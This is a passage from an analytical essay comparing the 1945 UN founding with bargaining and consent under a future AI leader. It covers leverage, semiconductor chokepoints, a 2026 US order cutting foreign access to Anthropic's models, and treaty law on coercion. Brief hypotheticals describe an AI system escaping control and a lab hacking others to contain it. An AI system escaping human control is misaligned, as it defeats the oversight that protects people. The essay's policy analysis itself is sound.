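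The founders of 1945 do not fully pass this test either, because they fought mostly for themselves. The Soviet Union had a pact with Germany until Germany attacked it, and the United States entered the war after Pearl Harbor. Mixed motives are therefore not an objection to an AI leader in particular. Unlike the founders, however, an AI leader has not made the sacrifices of a war.

### Gratitude and authority

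An AI leader might later change this by preventing a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or a system that nobody could control. Most people would then think, rightly, that it had earned something.

Two philosophers have argued that providing benefits does not by itself earn obedience. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagines neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns running it for a day. Nozick thinks a man who has enjoyed listening all year does not have to give up a day when his turn comes, because he never agreed to the scheme. A. John Simmons argued more narrowly in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979) that someone may owe a benefactor a fitting return, but that the benefactor has no special right to decide what it should be.

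For example, in July 1945, a month after the Charter was signed, the British voted Churchill out of office by a large margin, though he had led them through the war and was widely admired for it. Few people thought this unjust. At Yalta he had reminded Roosevelt and Stalin, who wanted an early conference, that he had an election to face.

The objection is weaker against temporary or limited power. People often give authority to someone who has served them well, as voters do with generals and mayors, because past service is evidence of how the person will behave. That is a reason to trust the leader more than an untested rival. Unlike a debt, this reason can change with new evidence, so it supports an appointment better than a permanent seat.

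A laboratory's claim to privilege can be weak on one ground and strong on another. Suppose a laboratory reaches AGI one month before its nearest competitor, after years of well-paid work by its staff. It has given up almost nothing, and its rival would have supplied the same benefits a month later, so it has almost no claim based on desert. But if its systems then improve very quickly, it may be the only organisation able to handle a new threat. It could then have a strong claim based on capacity for a time, and a special responsibility for whatever its own systems do.

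The second laboratory discovers that a rival's system has escaped control. It stops work on its own product, uses its computing power for months to contain the system, and publishes its methods so that others can help. The effort succeeds but leaves the laboratory nearly bankrupt, while two other companies pull ahead. The laboratory deserves a great deal, including compensation and public honour, and its directors have shown that they will put other people's safety first. But it may no longer be able to protect anyone. If capacity decided who got a permanent seat, one of the other two companies would get it, much as France got a seat and Poland did not.

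The laboratory's account would also be hard to check. Everyone could see that Germany had surrendered, but a disaster that never happened leaves little evidence, and the laboratory could have exaggerated the danger to damage a competitor. It may have broken into other people's computers to contain the rival's system, without permission from any government. Before giving it any reward beyond money, other states would want an independent investigation with access to its records and to whatever remained of the system.

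## What smaller states can withhold

The 45 delegations at San Francisco that did not get permanent seats in 1945 accepted terms that depended more on what each side could withhold from the other than on merit. Merit did not decide who got the permanent seats either. Any bargain with an AI leader, whether a state or a company, will also depend more on what each side can withhold, and some writers expect smaller states to have much less to withhold than they had in 1945.

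### Outside options and leverage

A party's outside option is what it gets if the talks fail. Leverage is the power to make another party worse off by withholding something it needs. A state with leverage lowers the other party's outside option, which makes that party willing to concede more to get a deal.

Suppose, for example, that an agreement between a leading state and a group of smaller states would produce a gain of 100 to share. Each side first gets as much as it could have had without a deal, and the two then split the rest equally. This is a simple case of the bargaining solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950.

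| Illustrative case | Leader's outside option | Smaller states' outside option | Remainder | Leader gets | Smaller states get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides need a deal | 40 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| The leader hardly needs one | 90 | 5 | 5 | 92.5 | 7.5 |
| The smaller states hold a chokepoint | 60 | 5 | 35 | 77.5 | 22.5 |

A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain that few suppliers control and nobody can replace quickly. In the third case, it triples the smaller states' share without improving their own outside option. If the leader's option is *a* and the smaller states' option is *b*, the leader gets 50 + (*a* − *b*)/2, so the smaller states gain half a point for every point they take off the leader's option. The leader can also gain by weakening the smaller states' option. If it could cut that option in the second case from 5 to 0, their share would fall from 7.5 to 5, and they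 would still be better off signing.

A reasonable alternative to dividing the remainder equally comes from the economist Ken Binmore and his colleagues, who argued in the 1980s that an outside option matters only if it beats what its holder would get anyway. On their view the two sides split the whole 100 evenly unless one of them would do better by leaving, in which case that side gets just enough to make it stay. The smaller states would get 50, 10 and 40 in the three cases, which makes the chokepoint worth 30 to them instead of 15.

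Both rules leave out the harm a state would do to itself by carrying out a threat. A state that would ruin itself by withholding its goods has less leverage than the table suggests. The example also treats the smaller states as one party, but a leader would probably try to deal with them separately.

### What smaller states held in 1945

Bases were the smaller states' most concrete asset. American forces used airfields in Brazil, Iceland, Panama and the Azores during the war, and Washington wanted to keep many of its foreign sites afterwards, but small states could refuse. In October 1945 the United States asked Iceland, which had about 130,000 people, to lease it three bases for 99 years. Iceland refused, and the Americans settled for limited use of one airport. In December 1947 Panama's National Assembly unanimously rejected a treaty that would have let American forces stay at their wartime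 sites outside the Canal Zone, and they left.

Some smaller states had raw materials. Belgium ruled the Congo, where a single mine, Shinkolobwe, produced most of the uranium for the first atomic bombs. In September 1944 Belgium gave the United States and Britain first claim on the ore. In return it got payment and a promise that it could share in any commercial use of atomic energy on fair terms. It got no say over the weapon, so even an essential material brought it commercial benefits but no political power.

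Access to their markets gave smaller states less leverage than usual, because much of the world had no dollars to spend. But American officials worried that a fall in exports would bring back the unemployment of the 1930s, so they had reason to want prosperous trading partners.

The founders also expected to need other countries' soldiers. In Article 43 of the Charter, all members promised to make troops, facilities and rights of passage available to the Security Council, under agreements they would negotiate "as soon as possible". Canada did not want the Council to send Canadians to war without giving Canada a vote. It won Article 44, which says that before the Council calls on a state outside it for troops, it must invite that state to join in the decisions about using them.

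No state has ever concluded an agreement under Article 43. The five permanent members could not agree on the size of their own contributions. The Soviet Union wanted all five to supply equal forces, while the others wanted each to supply what it was best able to. Canada's concession was therefore never used. But smaller states kept the right to refuse each request, which was more valuable. When the Council recommended help for South Korea in 1950, each state decided for itself, and only sixteen, including the United States, sent combat forces.

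The Latin American states had 20 of the 50 votes at San Francisco, enough to block any clause if they voted together, since each clause needed a two-thirds majority. Washington wanted all of them there. In January 1945 Stettinius feared that six would miss the conference because they had not qualified as United Nations, according to summaries of his diary in the US State Department's *List of papers*. All six met the terms set at Yalta in time. The United Nations yearbook dates Ecuador's signature to 7 February, and the other five followed within weeks. At the conference, the Latin American delegations insisted on inviting Argentina, which had declared war only in March. The University of San Francisco's *The 1945 San Francisco UNCIO Conference* records that Argentina was admitted after a long debate. Molotov had objected, but the Americans supported the Latin American demand.

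Every smaller state could also withhold its signature. The founders wanted an organisation that could claim to act for nearly everyone, and a charter with five signatures would have been one more alliance of strong states. This gave smaller states leverage as a group but hardly any individually. For example, the conference went ahead without Poland, which had been at war longer than any other member of the alliance in Europe.

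### How far the votes went

The veto was the best test of that collective leverage, because most of the smaller states disliked it. They started by asking questions about it. Forde and Evatt reported to Canberra that in May Cadogan had told the committee that, in his personal opinion, the veto did not block an inquiry into a dispute. Three weeks later the sponsors gave the smaller states a less favourable answer, taking the opposite position on investigations in their joint statement.

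The smaller states had no part in writing the great powers' interpretation of the veto. Time magazine reported that the five powers were meeting almost continuously about the veto and would not change the Yalta agreement. Four of them wanted to offer an interpretation that went "a small way" towards meeting the objections, while the Soviet Union insisted on the letter of the agreement. According to the American delegation's minutes, published by the US State Department, the powers adjusted the wording for one another. The Chinese, for example, asked for a passage explaining that the permanent members were getting no new right, because their predecessors in the League had always had a veto.

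Herbert Evatt, Australia's foreign minister, then proposed removing the veto from the peaceful settlement of disputes. The committee rejected his amendment by about twenty votes to ten, with some fifteen abstentions. During the debate the American senator Tom Connally ripped up a copy of the Charter as he told the delegates that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but they would also have torn up the Charter.

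The committee approved the whole voting clause in mid-June. Roughly thirty delegations voted for it, Cuba and Colombia voted against, and about fifteen abstained. If every abstaining delegation had voted no, the clause would have fallen just short of two-thirds. The smaller states therefore had enough votes, in principle, to stop the veto, but chose not to. Connally had described their alternative correctly. Without the great powers there would have been no organisation, and the great powers could have kept dealing directly with one another, as they had throughout the war. On 25 June the leaders of the delegations stood to show their approval of the Charter, according to a chronology reproduced by Statehood Hawaii (2020).

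The Latin Americans did better on regional defence. Under the Act of Chapultepec, agreed in Mexico City in March 1945, they and the United States would treat an attack on any American state as an attack on all. The Dumbarton Oaks proposals required regional groups to get the Council's authorisation before using force, so a single permanent member could have vetoed help for a country under attack. The Latin American delegations refused to give up their new pact, and the result was Article 51, which recognises an "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence" until the Council has acted. Truman also promised them a conference on a permanent defence treaty, and they signed the treaty at Rio de Janeiro in 1947.

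This was a real concession, but Washington gave up very little by making it. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, an influential Republican in the American delegation, also wanted to protect the hemisphere's arrangements, and the United States later relied on Article 51 when it founded NATO. The smaller states won only where a great power had little to lose by giving way, and they kept losing over the veto. In 1946 Cuba asked the General Assembly to call a conference to abolish the veto, but the Assembly only asked the permanent members not to let it hold up the Council's decisions.

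### Why an AI leader might need less

Much of what smaller states offered in 1945 depended on people, such as soldiers, miners and customers. An AI leader whose systems can do most human work might not need them.

Smaller states' threats to withhold trade would lose some of their force first. The United States imports goods and services worth about a seventh of its output, which is a rough measure of what all other countries together could withhold today. If machines could make those goods at home at a similar price, an embargo would hurt much less. Infobae's *El impacto de la revolución de la inteligencia artificial y la robótica* (2026), an opinion article about the effects of AI outside the United States and China, argues that the full impact will come when AI is combined with robotics and other automation. It gives no measurements, and so far AI has done far better at computer work than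 at mining or factory work. Even a fully automated economy would need copper, energy and land, though it might not need foreign labour.

Automated forces would reduce the need for allied troops. Britain had relied on Indian volunteers during the war, and the governments drafting Article 43 assumed that peace enforcement would take soldiers from many countries. A leader with large numbers of drones and robots could act alone, without having to persuade any parliament. Bases might keep their value longer than troops, because most drones have a short range and must be launched from nearby.

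Smaller states also increasingly depend on services that the leader's country can switch off. Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, recounts that Ukrainian sea drones lost their connection in 2022 on the way to attack Russian ships in Crimea, because Elon Musk had decided not to activate his Starlink satellite service there. During the war between the United States and Iran that began in February 2026, the American company Planet Labs withheld satellite images of the region at the White House's request. Gupta argues that middle powers, influential states that cannot match the strongest states alone, are building foreign AI into their armed forces without protection against its withdrawal. They could train their own models, but they would still need foreign chips and cloud services.

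### The access cut of June 2026

In the summer of 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could cut off other countries' access to AI. Anthropic had announced that it would give governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries access to Mythos, its most advanced model, which was unusually good at hacking. Less than two weeks later, Washington ordered the company to end all foreign access, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), a paper by Sam Winter-Levy and two colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy research organisation.

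The order, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, came on 12 June. It required any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, to get an export licence to use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, the more limited public version (News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks*, 2026). This included Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans (Financial Express' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic’s powerful AI models*). Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (2026) reported that the company called the order disproportionate.

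The government was reportedly concerned that users could get around the models' safeguards, a problem that Amazon and other companies had pointed out. It first let about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure return to Mythos 5. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them. These details come from Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Financial Express describes a full reversal of the order, but News Anyway reports that Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to vetted American organisations. Lifting the legal ban did not oblige Anthropic to reopen its most dangerous model to foreigners.

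Europeans reacted angrily. The European AI Forum, an industry group, described the affair as "No warning. No right of appeal. No European veto." MLex's *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI* reported on 15 June that the EU wanted cooperation on developing frontier AI systems. The published accounts attribute the reversal to talks between Anthropic and the US government, and none credits foreign pressure.

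In the terms of the bargaining example, Washington lowered other countries' outside options with one letter and restored them when it chose. But American customers also lost the models for up to eighteen days, and the US National Security Agency reportedly lost Mythos. A leader that could reliably check users' nationality would avoid most of that disruption next time.

Using such a threat also encourages other countries to prepare for the next one. In the autumn the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, announced a $1.6 billion investment in the Canadian AI company Cohere and told reporters that Canada was not waiting for people it did not know or trust to decide the future of AI elsewhere (Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*). Whether this produces a real alternative depends on how far Cohere falls behind the leading American labs.

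### Supplies that the leader cannot yet replace

The United States has most of the world's AI computing power, but other countries make much of the equipment it depends on. The table gives the main examples, with approximate market shares for 2025. The last column gives rough estimates that assume ordinary industrial progress, without help from much more capable AI.

| What the leader needs | Main suppliers | How long replacement might take |
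|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips | ASML of the Netherlands, the only maker | A decade or more |
| The most advanced chips | TSMC of Taiwan, about 90 per cent | Several years, and already under way |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, most of the supply | A few years, since the American company Micron also makes it |
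| Refined rare earths, used in magnets and motors | China, about 90 per cent | Five to ten years |
| Electricity and sites for data centres | Gulf states, Norway and others | Little time, at a higher cost |
| Customers | The EU and other rich economies | Impossible to estimate, because it depends on how much the leader still needs to sell |

ASML's position is the strongest. It spent about seventeen years and more than six billion euros developing these machines, each of which contains around 100,000 parts from thousands of suppliers. China has been trying to copy them because it cannot buy them. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had a prototype that produced the right kind of light but had not made a working chip, and that the government hoped for chips by 2028. The United States would find the machines easier to copy, since ASML's light sources come from a subsidiary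 in San Diego. The subsidiary also gives Washington power over ASML, which it has used to press the Dutch government to keep the machines from China.

Taiwan appears to have great leverage as a maker of advanced chips, but it would be hard to use. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in 2020 and began making chips there about four years later, so the United States could not quickly replace the company's Taiwanese factories. But Taiwan relies on the United States to deter a Chinese invasion. If it withheld chips from Washington, it might lose the protection that keeps it independent, leaving it with a worse outside option than the leader's. South Korea, which hosts about 28,500 American troops, has a milder version of the same problem, and its leverage over memory chips is limited because the United States has a domestic supplier in Micron.

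Energy and sites give smaller states less leverage. The Gulf states have cheap power and have attracted large data centre projects, but the leader can build at home if it accepts higher costs. Sites abroad are also vulnerable to attack. In 2026 Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure, according to Gupta.

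China's rare earths show that a chokepoint can win concessions from even the strongest state. On 9 October 2025 China announced broad controls on rare earth exports. By the end of the month the United States had agreed to lower some tariffs and to suspend a new rule against the subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese firms, and China had suspended its new controls for a year. But China is a large state that could survive American retaliation, which would be much harder for a smaller state such as the Netherlands.

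Chokepoints also lose their value once their holders use them or the leader notices the danger. Belgium's uranium ore, from the Congo, seemed indispensable around 1945. But the US government paid bonuses to prospectors who found uranium at home, and by the late 1950s American mines were among the largest in the world. The Congolese mine closed in 1960. More recently, Ukraine made about half the world's purified neon for chipmaking until Russia invaded in 2022 and the two main Ukrainian producers stopped work. Chipmakers adapted far faster than the US had with uranium, and kept production going by using their stocks, recycling gas and finding other suppliers.

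Whether a chokepoint takes effect before the leader can do without it matters more than how long it lasts. Withholding new lithography machines would not stop the chips already running in American data centres, which last for around five years. If an intelligence explosion needed only those chips and finished within a year, ASML's refusal would come too late. The refusal might stop the leader for years if it had to build many more chips. ASML could have a faster effect by withholding the servicing and spare parts that its existing machines constantly need. Bloomberg also reported in 2024 that the company could remotely disable its machines in Taiwan.

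A leader with far better AI might shorten all the estimates in the table, but probably by different amounts. AI could greatly speed up the design of a new lithography machine. It could do less to shorten the time needed to polish mirrors, pour concrete or open a mine, unless the leader also had large numbers of robots. A smaller state's leverage would therefore last longer where work is slow for physical reasons than where the obstacle is knowledge.

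### Pooling leverage, or selling it

Smaller states could do better by acting together. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that a group could preserve some independence. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* argues that a partnership of India, France and Japan, for example, could win better terms by threatening to switch to open-weight models if Washington restricted access. It cites the precedent of Airbus, which France, Germany and Britain built up from the 1960s because none of them could compete with American aircraft makers alone.

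In the illustrative numbers, if a usable alternative raised the smaller states' outside option from 5 to 20 while a chokepoint held the leader's at 60, the smaller states' share would rise from 22.5 to 30. But the strength of the threat depends on how good the alternative is. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so a country that switched might be exchanging one dependence for another, though nobody can withdraw a model that the country has already downloaded.

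Building an alternative is expensive. *Capability club*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, notes that the United States and China released 73 leading models in 2024, against 13 from the rest of the world, and recommends that the EU start a club of middle powers to share the costs. *A blueprint for multinational advanced AI development*, a memo from seven research institutes published by the Paris Peace Forum, argues that a coordinated group of states can still afford to train a frontier model but that "the window is closing". Each country also has a reason to leave such a club, since the leader can offer it privileged access individually.

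The United States is already making offers of this kind. In 2025 it launched Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supplies of AI, chips and raw materials among friendly countries. Norway joined in 2026, hoping to strengthen its economic security (the Norwegian government's *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative*). The other participants included Japan, Britain and India (Digital Watch's *Norway joins Pax Silica initiative to secure AI and semiconductor supply chains*), and in June nearly three dozen countries signed a further declaration (MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration*). Members may get better access to American technology. In return they help the United States find substitutes for one another's supplies, which could weaken each member's leverage.

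Forethought's plan for an Intelsat-like body is a more generous bargain of the same sort, since it rewards four chip-supplying states with founder status. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, is not on its list of founders, so holding a chokepoint evidently does not guarantee a place even in a plan meant to reward it.

### Carnegie's four scenarios

How much leverage smaller states need depends on how AI develops. In October 2026, Winter-Levy and his colleagues published four scenarios based on how fast the most advanced systems improve and on the "frontier premium", the size of the gap between those systems and cheap substitutes such as open-source models.

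In their "Chokepoint World", AI progresses fast and one company or a small group gains a large lead. Others cannot easily copy its systems, partly because the laboratories learn to block distillation, the training of a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. The United States keeps its lead in chips, and its security agencies press for tighter limits on access as the models become more dangerous. Allied governments may get special access, but the public outside the United States does not. The best choice for some middle powers is then to hold a position in the supply chain that makes Washington reluctant to cut them off.

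Judging by the names of the other three scenarios, "Tiered Access" assumes slow progress and a large gap, "Transform or Die" assumes fast progress and a small gap, and "Adopt for Advantage" assumes slow progress and a small gap. A small gap makes an access cut like the one in June 2026 much less frightening, because the affected countries could turn to something nearly as good. A middle power would then do better to spend its money on using AI well than on guarding a place in the supply chain.

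Winter-Levy and his colleagues recommend looking for chokepoints anyway, because they are useful in almost every scenario and most valuable in those that threaten middle powers most. The advice is sound for the few countries that can follow it. Taiwan began investing in chips decades before anyone could know how much they would matter, and if a government starts now, the leader might replace its speciality before it is ready. The two variables also leave out whether the leader can automate physical industry. Such automation would weaken even a well-chosen chokepoint, and it is most likely in the fast world, where countries would rely on chokepoints most.

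### The joint statement of September 2026

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a joint statement initiated by Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. The leaders asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain thresholds of capability.

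The Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), counted 22 leaders, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The 20 countries were:

- in Europe, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain;
- elsewhere, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

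The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out, and neither was Russia. The initial group therefore included no permanent member of the Security Council, whereas in 1945 four of the five (all but France) drafted the main proposals and sponsored the conference that turned them into a treaty. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were also absent, so the Netherlands was the only signatory with a commanding position in the chip supply chain.

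The signatories did not say what they would do if the leading states and companies ignored them. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave a typical reason for signing when he said that the risks cross borders and so need international cooperation (The Straits Times, *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). The next day, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI in his address to the General Assembly, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), a response from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to build superintelligence.

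Aguirre urged every country to shut companies out of its market if they could not meet basic safety requirements. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, said in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, while the EU could already hold AI companies liable under its existing laws and threaten them with fines in the billions. Market access is probably the strongest leverage the September signatories share, but it works only while the companies still need foreign customers. A country that excluded the best models would also harm itself, repeating part of what Washington did to it in June.

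The statement stayed open to other leaders. On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron held a remote meeting of governments and companies to back a different text, on sharing information about risks and warning one another of serious incidents. Canada, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain endorsed it, Global News reported, and Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, took part in the meeting. Three days later Britain and Norway agreed to cooperate on AI computing, defence and security testing, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*.

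Seven companies joined the Paris meeting, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French firm Mistral. The French presidency announced neither a timetable nor penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The companies evidently still thought it worth accommodating foreign governments, at least with promises that required little of them.

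## State consent and rule by decisive capability

Most smaller states disliked the veto in 1945 but signed the Charter because the alternative was no organisation at all. Their signatures still expressed meaningful consent, since each government could have refused and carried on much as before. A holder of a decisive strategic advantage could collect the same signatures from governments that had no such choice. Bargaining strength explains what terms the weaker side gets, but not whether its agreement gives the stronger side a right to rule.

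### What counts as consent

To consent is to give someone a permission or a right they did not have before. A patient who agrees to an operation lets the surgeon do what would otherwise be an assault. A state that consents to a treaty gives the other parties the right to demand that it keep the terms.

Three other things look like consent from outside, and each can keep the peace for decades. *Acquiescence* means going along with something without agreeing to it, as villagers do when they give up protesting against a dam. *Endorsement after the fact* can bind people from then on, but it cannot show that the founders had permission at the time. *Compliance under threat* means obeying to avoid harm, as a shopkeeper does when he pays a gang not to break his windows.

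Consent normally requires that a party know roughly what it is agreeing to, have a tolerable alternative, and not be coerced. It also requires that anyone who signs for others have the authority to speak for them. The legal scholar Samantha Besson similarly holds that a democratic state's consent must be free, fair and informed, and must respect basic political equality.

A party can be free from coercion and still have no tolerable alternative. Suppose a traveller dying of thirst in a desert meets a man selling water, who asks for everything the traveller owns. The man did not put him there and threatens nothing, so the seller is not coercing the traveller. But the traveller has no tolerable alternative, and few people would hold him to the bargain once he got home. Governments dealing with an AI leader might be in the traveller's position.

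### Signing, ratifying and staying out

In 1945 the Charter bound a state only after its delegates had signed the text and its institutions at home had ratified it. The United Nations' *Article 110* required signatory states to ratify "in accordance with their respective constitutional processes". In the United States this meant a two-thirds vote in the Senate, while in the Soviet Union the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet approved whatever the party leadership sent it.

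Article 110 also provided that the Charter would take effect once the five permanent members and a majority of the other signatories (at least 24 of 46) had deposited their ratifications in Washington. Any one of the five could therefore have prevented the UN's founding, while 22 of the others could have refused to ratify without preventing it. A state that refused would still have stayed out of the UN. The Charter took effect in October with 29 ratifications and did not yet bind the remaining signatories. Belgium, the last to ratify, did so at the end of December and still counted as an original member.

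States that joined the UN agreed in advance to some decisions they might dislike. An amendment under Article 108, for example, binds even the members that voted against it. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, use the example of a club, whose members have a reason to follow the rules because they agreed to them, whatever they think of a particular rule. Club members can usually resign, but the Charter has no clause on leaving. A committee at San Francisco recorded that the organisation would not force a member to stay if exceptional circumstances drove it to leave, or if an amendment it could not accept changed its obligations.

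President Sukarno withdrew Indonesia from the UN in January 1965 because Malaysia, whose existence he opposed, had taken a seat on the Security Council. The army then pushed Sukarno aside, and in September 1966 the new government announced that it would resume full cooperation. Indonesia took its seat again without having to apply for readmission. UN officials treated the twenty months as a pause in cooperation, so the episode did not settle whether a member has a right to leave, but nobody tried to stop Indonesia from leaving.

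Switzerland stayed out of the UN for 57 years. About three-quarters of its voters rejected membership in 1986, and about 55 per cent approved it in 2002. While outside, it hosted the UN's European headquarters in Geneva, belonged to many UN agencies and grew rich. It lost little by refusing, so its later decision to join is about as clear a case of state consent as one could find. It was also unusually lucky, because every side found a neutral Switzerland useful. Even non-members were partly within the system, since Article 2(6) of the UN Charter requires the organisation to ensure that they act on its principles as far as is necessary for peace.

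### People without a voice in 1945

The governments at San Francisco could refuse the Charter, but they had less information than the great powers and limited control over the text. The four sponsors had already settled most of it, and they could veto amendments that other countries proposed, according to van der Merwe and Hadshar. American intelligence was also reading other delegations' diplomatic cables, so the Americans knew where those governments had doubts. The Soviet Union had its own sources inside the American delegation. The spying made the bargaining less fair, but it did not deceive anyone about the terms of the Charter, which was some 9,000 words long and could be read in an hour.

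A worse defect was that some signatories had no authority to speak for the people they ruled. By the UN's count, about 750 million people, nearly a third of the world's population, lived in colonies and other dependent territories in 1945. Their rulers signed for them or ignored them. The total must include India, which had around 400 million people. India did sign, but its British-run government had chosen the delegation. Vijaya Lakshmi Pandit, whose brother Jawaharlal Nehru was in a British prison, went to San Francisco on her own to say that the official delegates did not represent Indians. In Article 73 the colonial powers accepted the well-being of their subjects as "a sacred trust", but the subjects had no chance to accept or refuse them as trustees.

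The defeated states had no say either. Germany, Italy and Japan were not invited to the conference, and Articles 53 and 107 of the Charter exempted the victors' actions against them from its normal limits on force. Italy joined the UN in 1955, Japan in 1956 and the two German states in 1973. The articles are still in the Charter, although the General Assembly called them obsolete in 1995.

Many signatories did not represent their own people. They included the Soviet Union, Saudi Arabia and Nicaragua, which was ruled by the dictator Anastasio Somoza. French women voted for the first time four days after the conference opened. Jan Smuts, the South African prime minister, helped to write the preamble, which refers to fundamental human rights, while hardly any of his country's black majority could vote.

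The United States is one of the better cases. Polls cited by van der Merwe and Hadshar found that 43 per cent of Americans had heard of the Dumbarton Oaks proposals in December 1944 and 60 per cent by March 1945. Support for the conference rose from 60 per cent in January to 80 per cent after Yalta. The State Department was running a large publicity campaign at the time, so these figures show that the government had persuaded the public, but Americans could still have voted against the policy.

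Most of the colonies later became independent and joined the UN, including seventeen new states in 1960 alone. Each could have stayed out, so they did consent to membership, but their approval of the founding came after the fact, much as people sometimes come to accept a constitution that outsiders imposed on them. By then other states held the permanent seats, and the new members could not change that. An order founded today could do better, since nearly every former colony now has its own government that could sign or refuse, though those governments may not represent their people.

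### The law on coerced treaties

For most of history, a treaty imposed by force was valid. *Lawful Ends to Unlawful Wars* (Rasmussen 2025) explains the reasoning through the eighteenth-century jurist Jean-Jacques Burlamaqui, who argued that if a defeated state's promises did not bind it, the victor would have every reason to destroy it instead of making peace. Lawyers of the time therefore accepted the partitions of Poland and the treaties that European powers forced on China.

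The rule changed after states renounced war in the Paris pact of 1928. After Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, Henry Stimson, the American Secretary of State, announced that the United States would not recognise gains made in breach of the pact. The League's Assembly declared in 1932 that its members had a duty to do the same. In March 1939 Hitler summoned the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, to Berlin, where Göring threatened to bomb Prague. Hácha collapsed, doctors revived him, and before dawn he signed his country over to Germany.

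The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains the modern rule. Under Article 51, a state's consent has no legal effect if someone obtained it by threatening the state's representative personally. Under Article 52, a treaty is void if it was obtained through force or threats of force that breach the principles of the UN Charter. Other articles cover mistakes, fraud, bribery and officials who exceed their powers.

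These grounds cover the conditions of consent unevenly.

| Condition of consent | Ground for invalidity in the Vienna Convention | Does later acquiescence remove the objection? |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Error and fraud (Articles 48 and 49) | Yes |
| Authority to sign | Breach of national rules on making treaties, officials exceeding their instructions, bribery (Articles 46, 47 and 50) | Yes |
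| No coercion | Threats against a representative, or force against the state (Articles 51 and 52) | No |
| A tolerable alternative | None | Not applicable |

The law requires little of the person who consents on a state's behalf. A dictator's signature is valid if he followed his country's own rules for making treaties. A state that signed because it had no alternative cannot challenge the treaty on that ground, though having alternatives is the condition that a large lead in AI would threaten most.

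Article 52 voids a treaty only if unlawful force caused it. A treaty that the parties would have concluded anyway survives, and so does one imposed through self-defence or through action that the Security Council has approved. Rasmussen thinks the Council can also rescue a treaty by approving the force afterwards, although other lawyers dispute this. If he is right, an AI leader with the Council's approval could lawfully impose terms on a smaller state. It would need all five permanent members to vote in favour or abstain, so the vetoes created in 1945 would still give some protection.

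Possessing overwhelming power does not in itself count as a threat. In 1996 the International Court of Justice declined to rule that keeping nuclear weapons for deterrence was always an unlawful threat of force. An AI leader that could disarm everyone but never mentioned it would probably not be making an unlawful threat either. If it did disarm another state without bloodshed, say by disabling its weapons through computer networks, lawyers would disagree about whether that was force. Many governments judge whether a cyberattack counts as force by comparing its effects with those of a physical attack.

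The rule can be hard to apply even where the use of force is obvious. *Bombs for Bargains* (Opinio Juris, July 2026) considered whether a possible agreement between Iran and the United States would be valid if reached under sustained military pressure. Negotiations often take place during wars and between very unequal states, so lawyers struggle to say where ordinary pressure ends and coercion begins.

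The United States has signed the Vienna Convention but never ratified it. The rule on coercion still applies to it, because the International Court regards that rule as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the Convention. Agreements between a company and a state are a bigger gap. They are not treaties in the Convention's sense, so its rules on coercion would not cover terms that a company leading in AI extracted from a government.

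### Economic pressure

In the 1960s the Soviet bloc and many developing countries wanted "force" to include economic and political pressure. Nineteen states proposed an amendment to say so, which most industrial democracies opposed. The nineteen withdrew it in return for a separate declaration condemning military, political or economic pressure to conclude a treaty. The conference adopted this non-binding declaration by 102 votes to none, with four abstentions. Most lawyers conclude that Article 52 covers only armed force.

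Just Security's *Negotiations at Gunpoint* (2025) argues for a wider reading, in which economic pressure counts as force when its results are as grave as those of an armed attack. Hersch Lauterpacht, who drafted an early version of the rule for the UN, thought that starving a country by cutting off its imports could amount to physical compulsion. The wider reading is a minority view, and the withdrawn amendment is evidence against it, but it explains why some 100 governments voted to condemn economic pressure.

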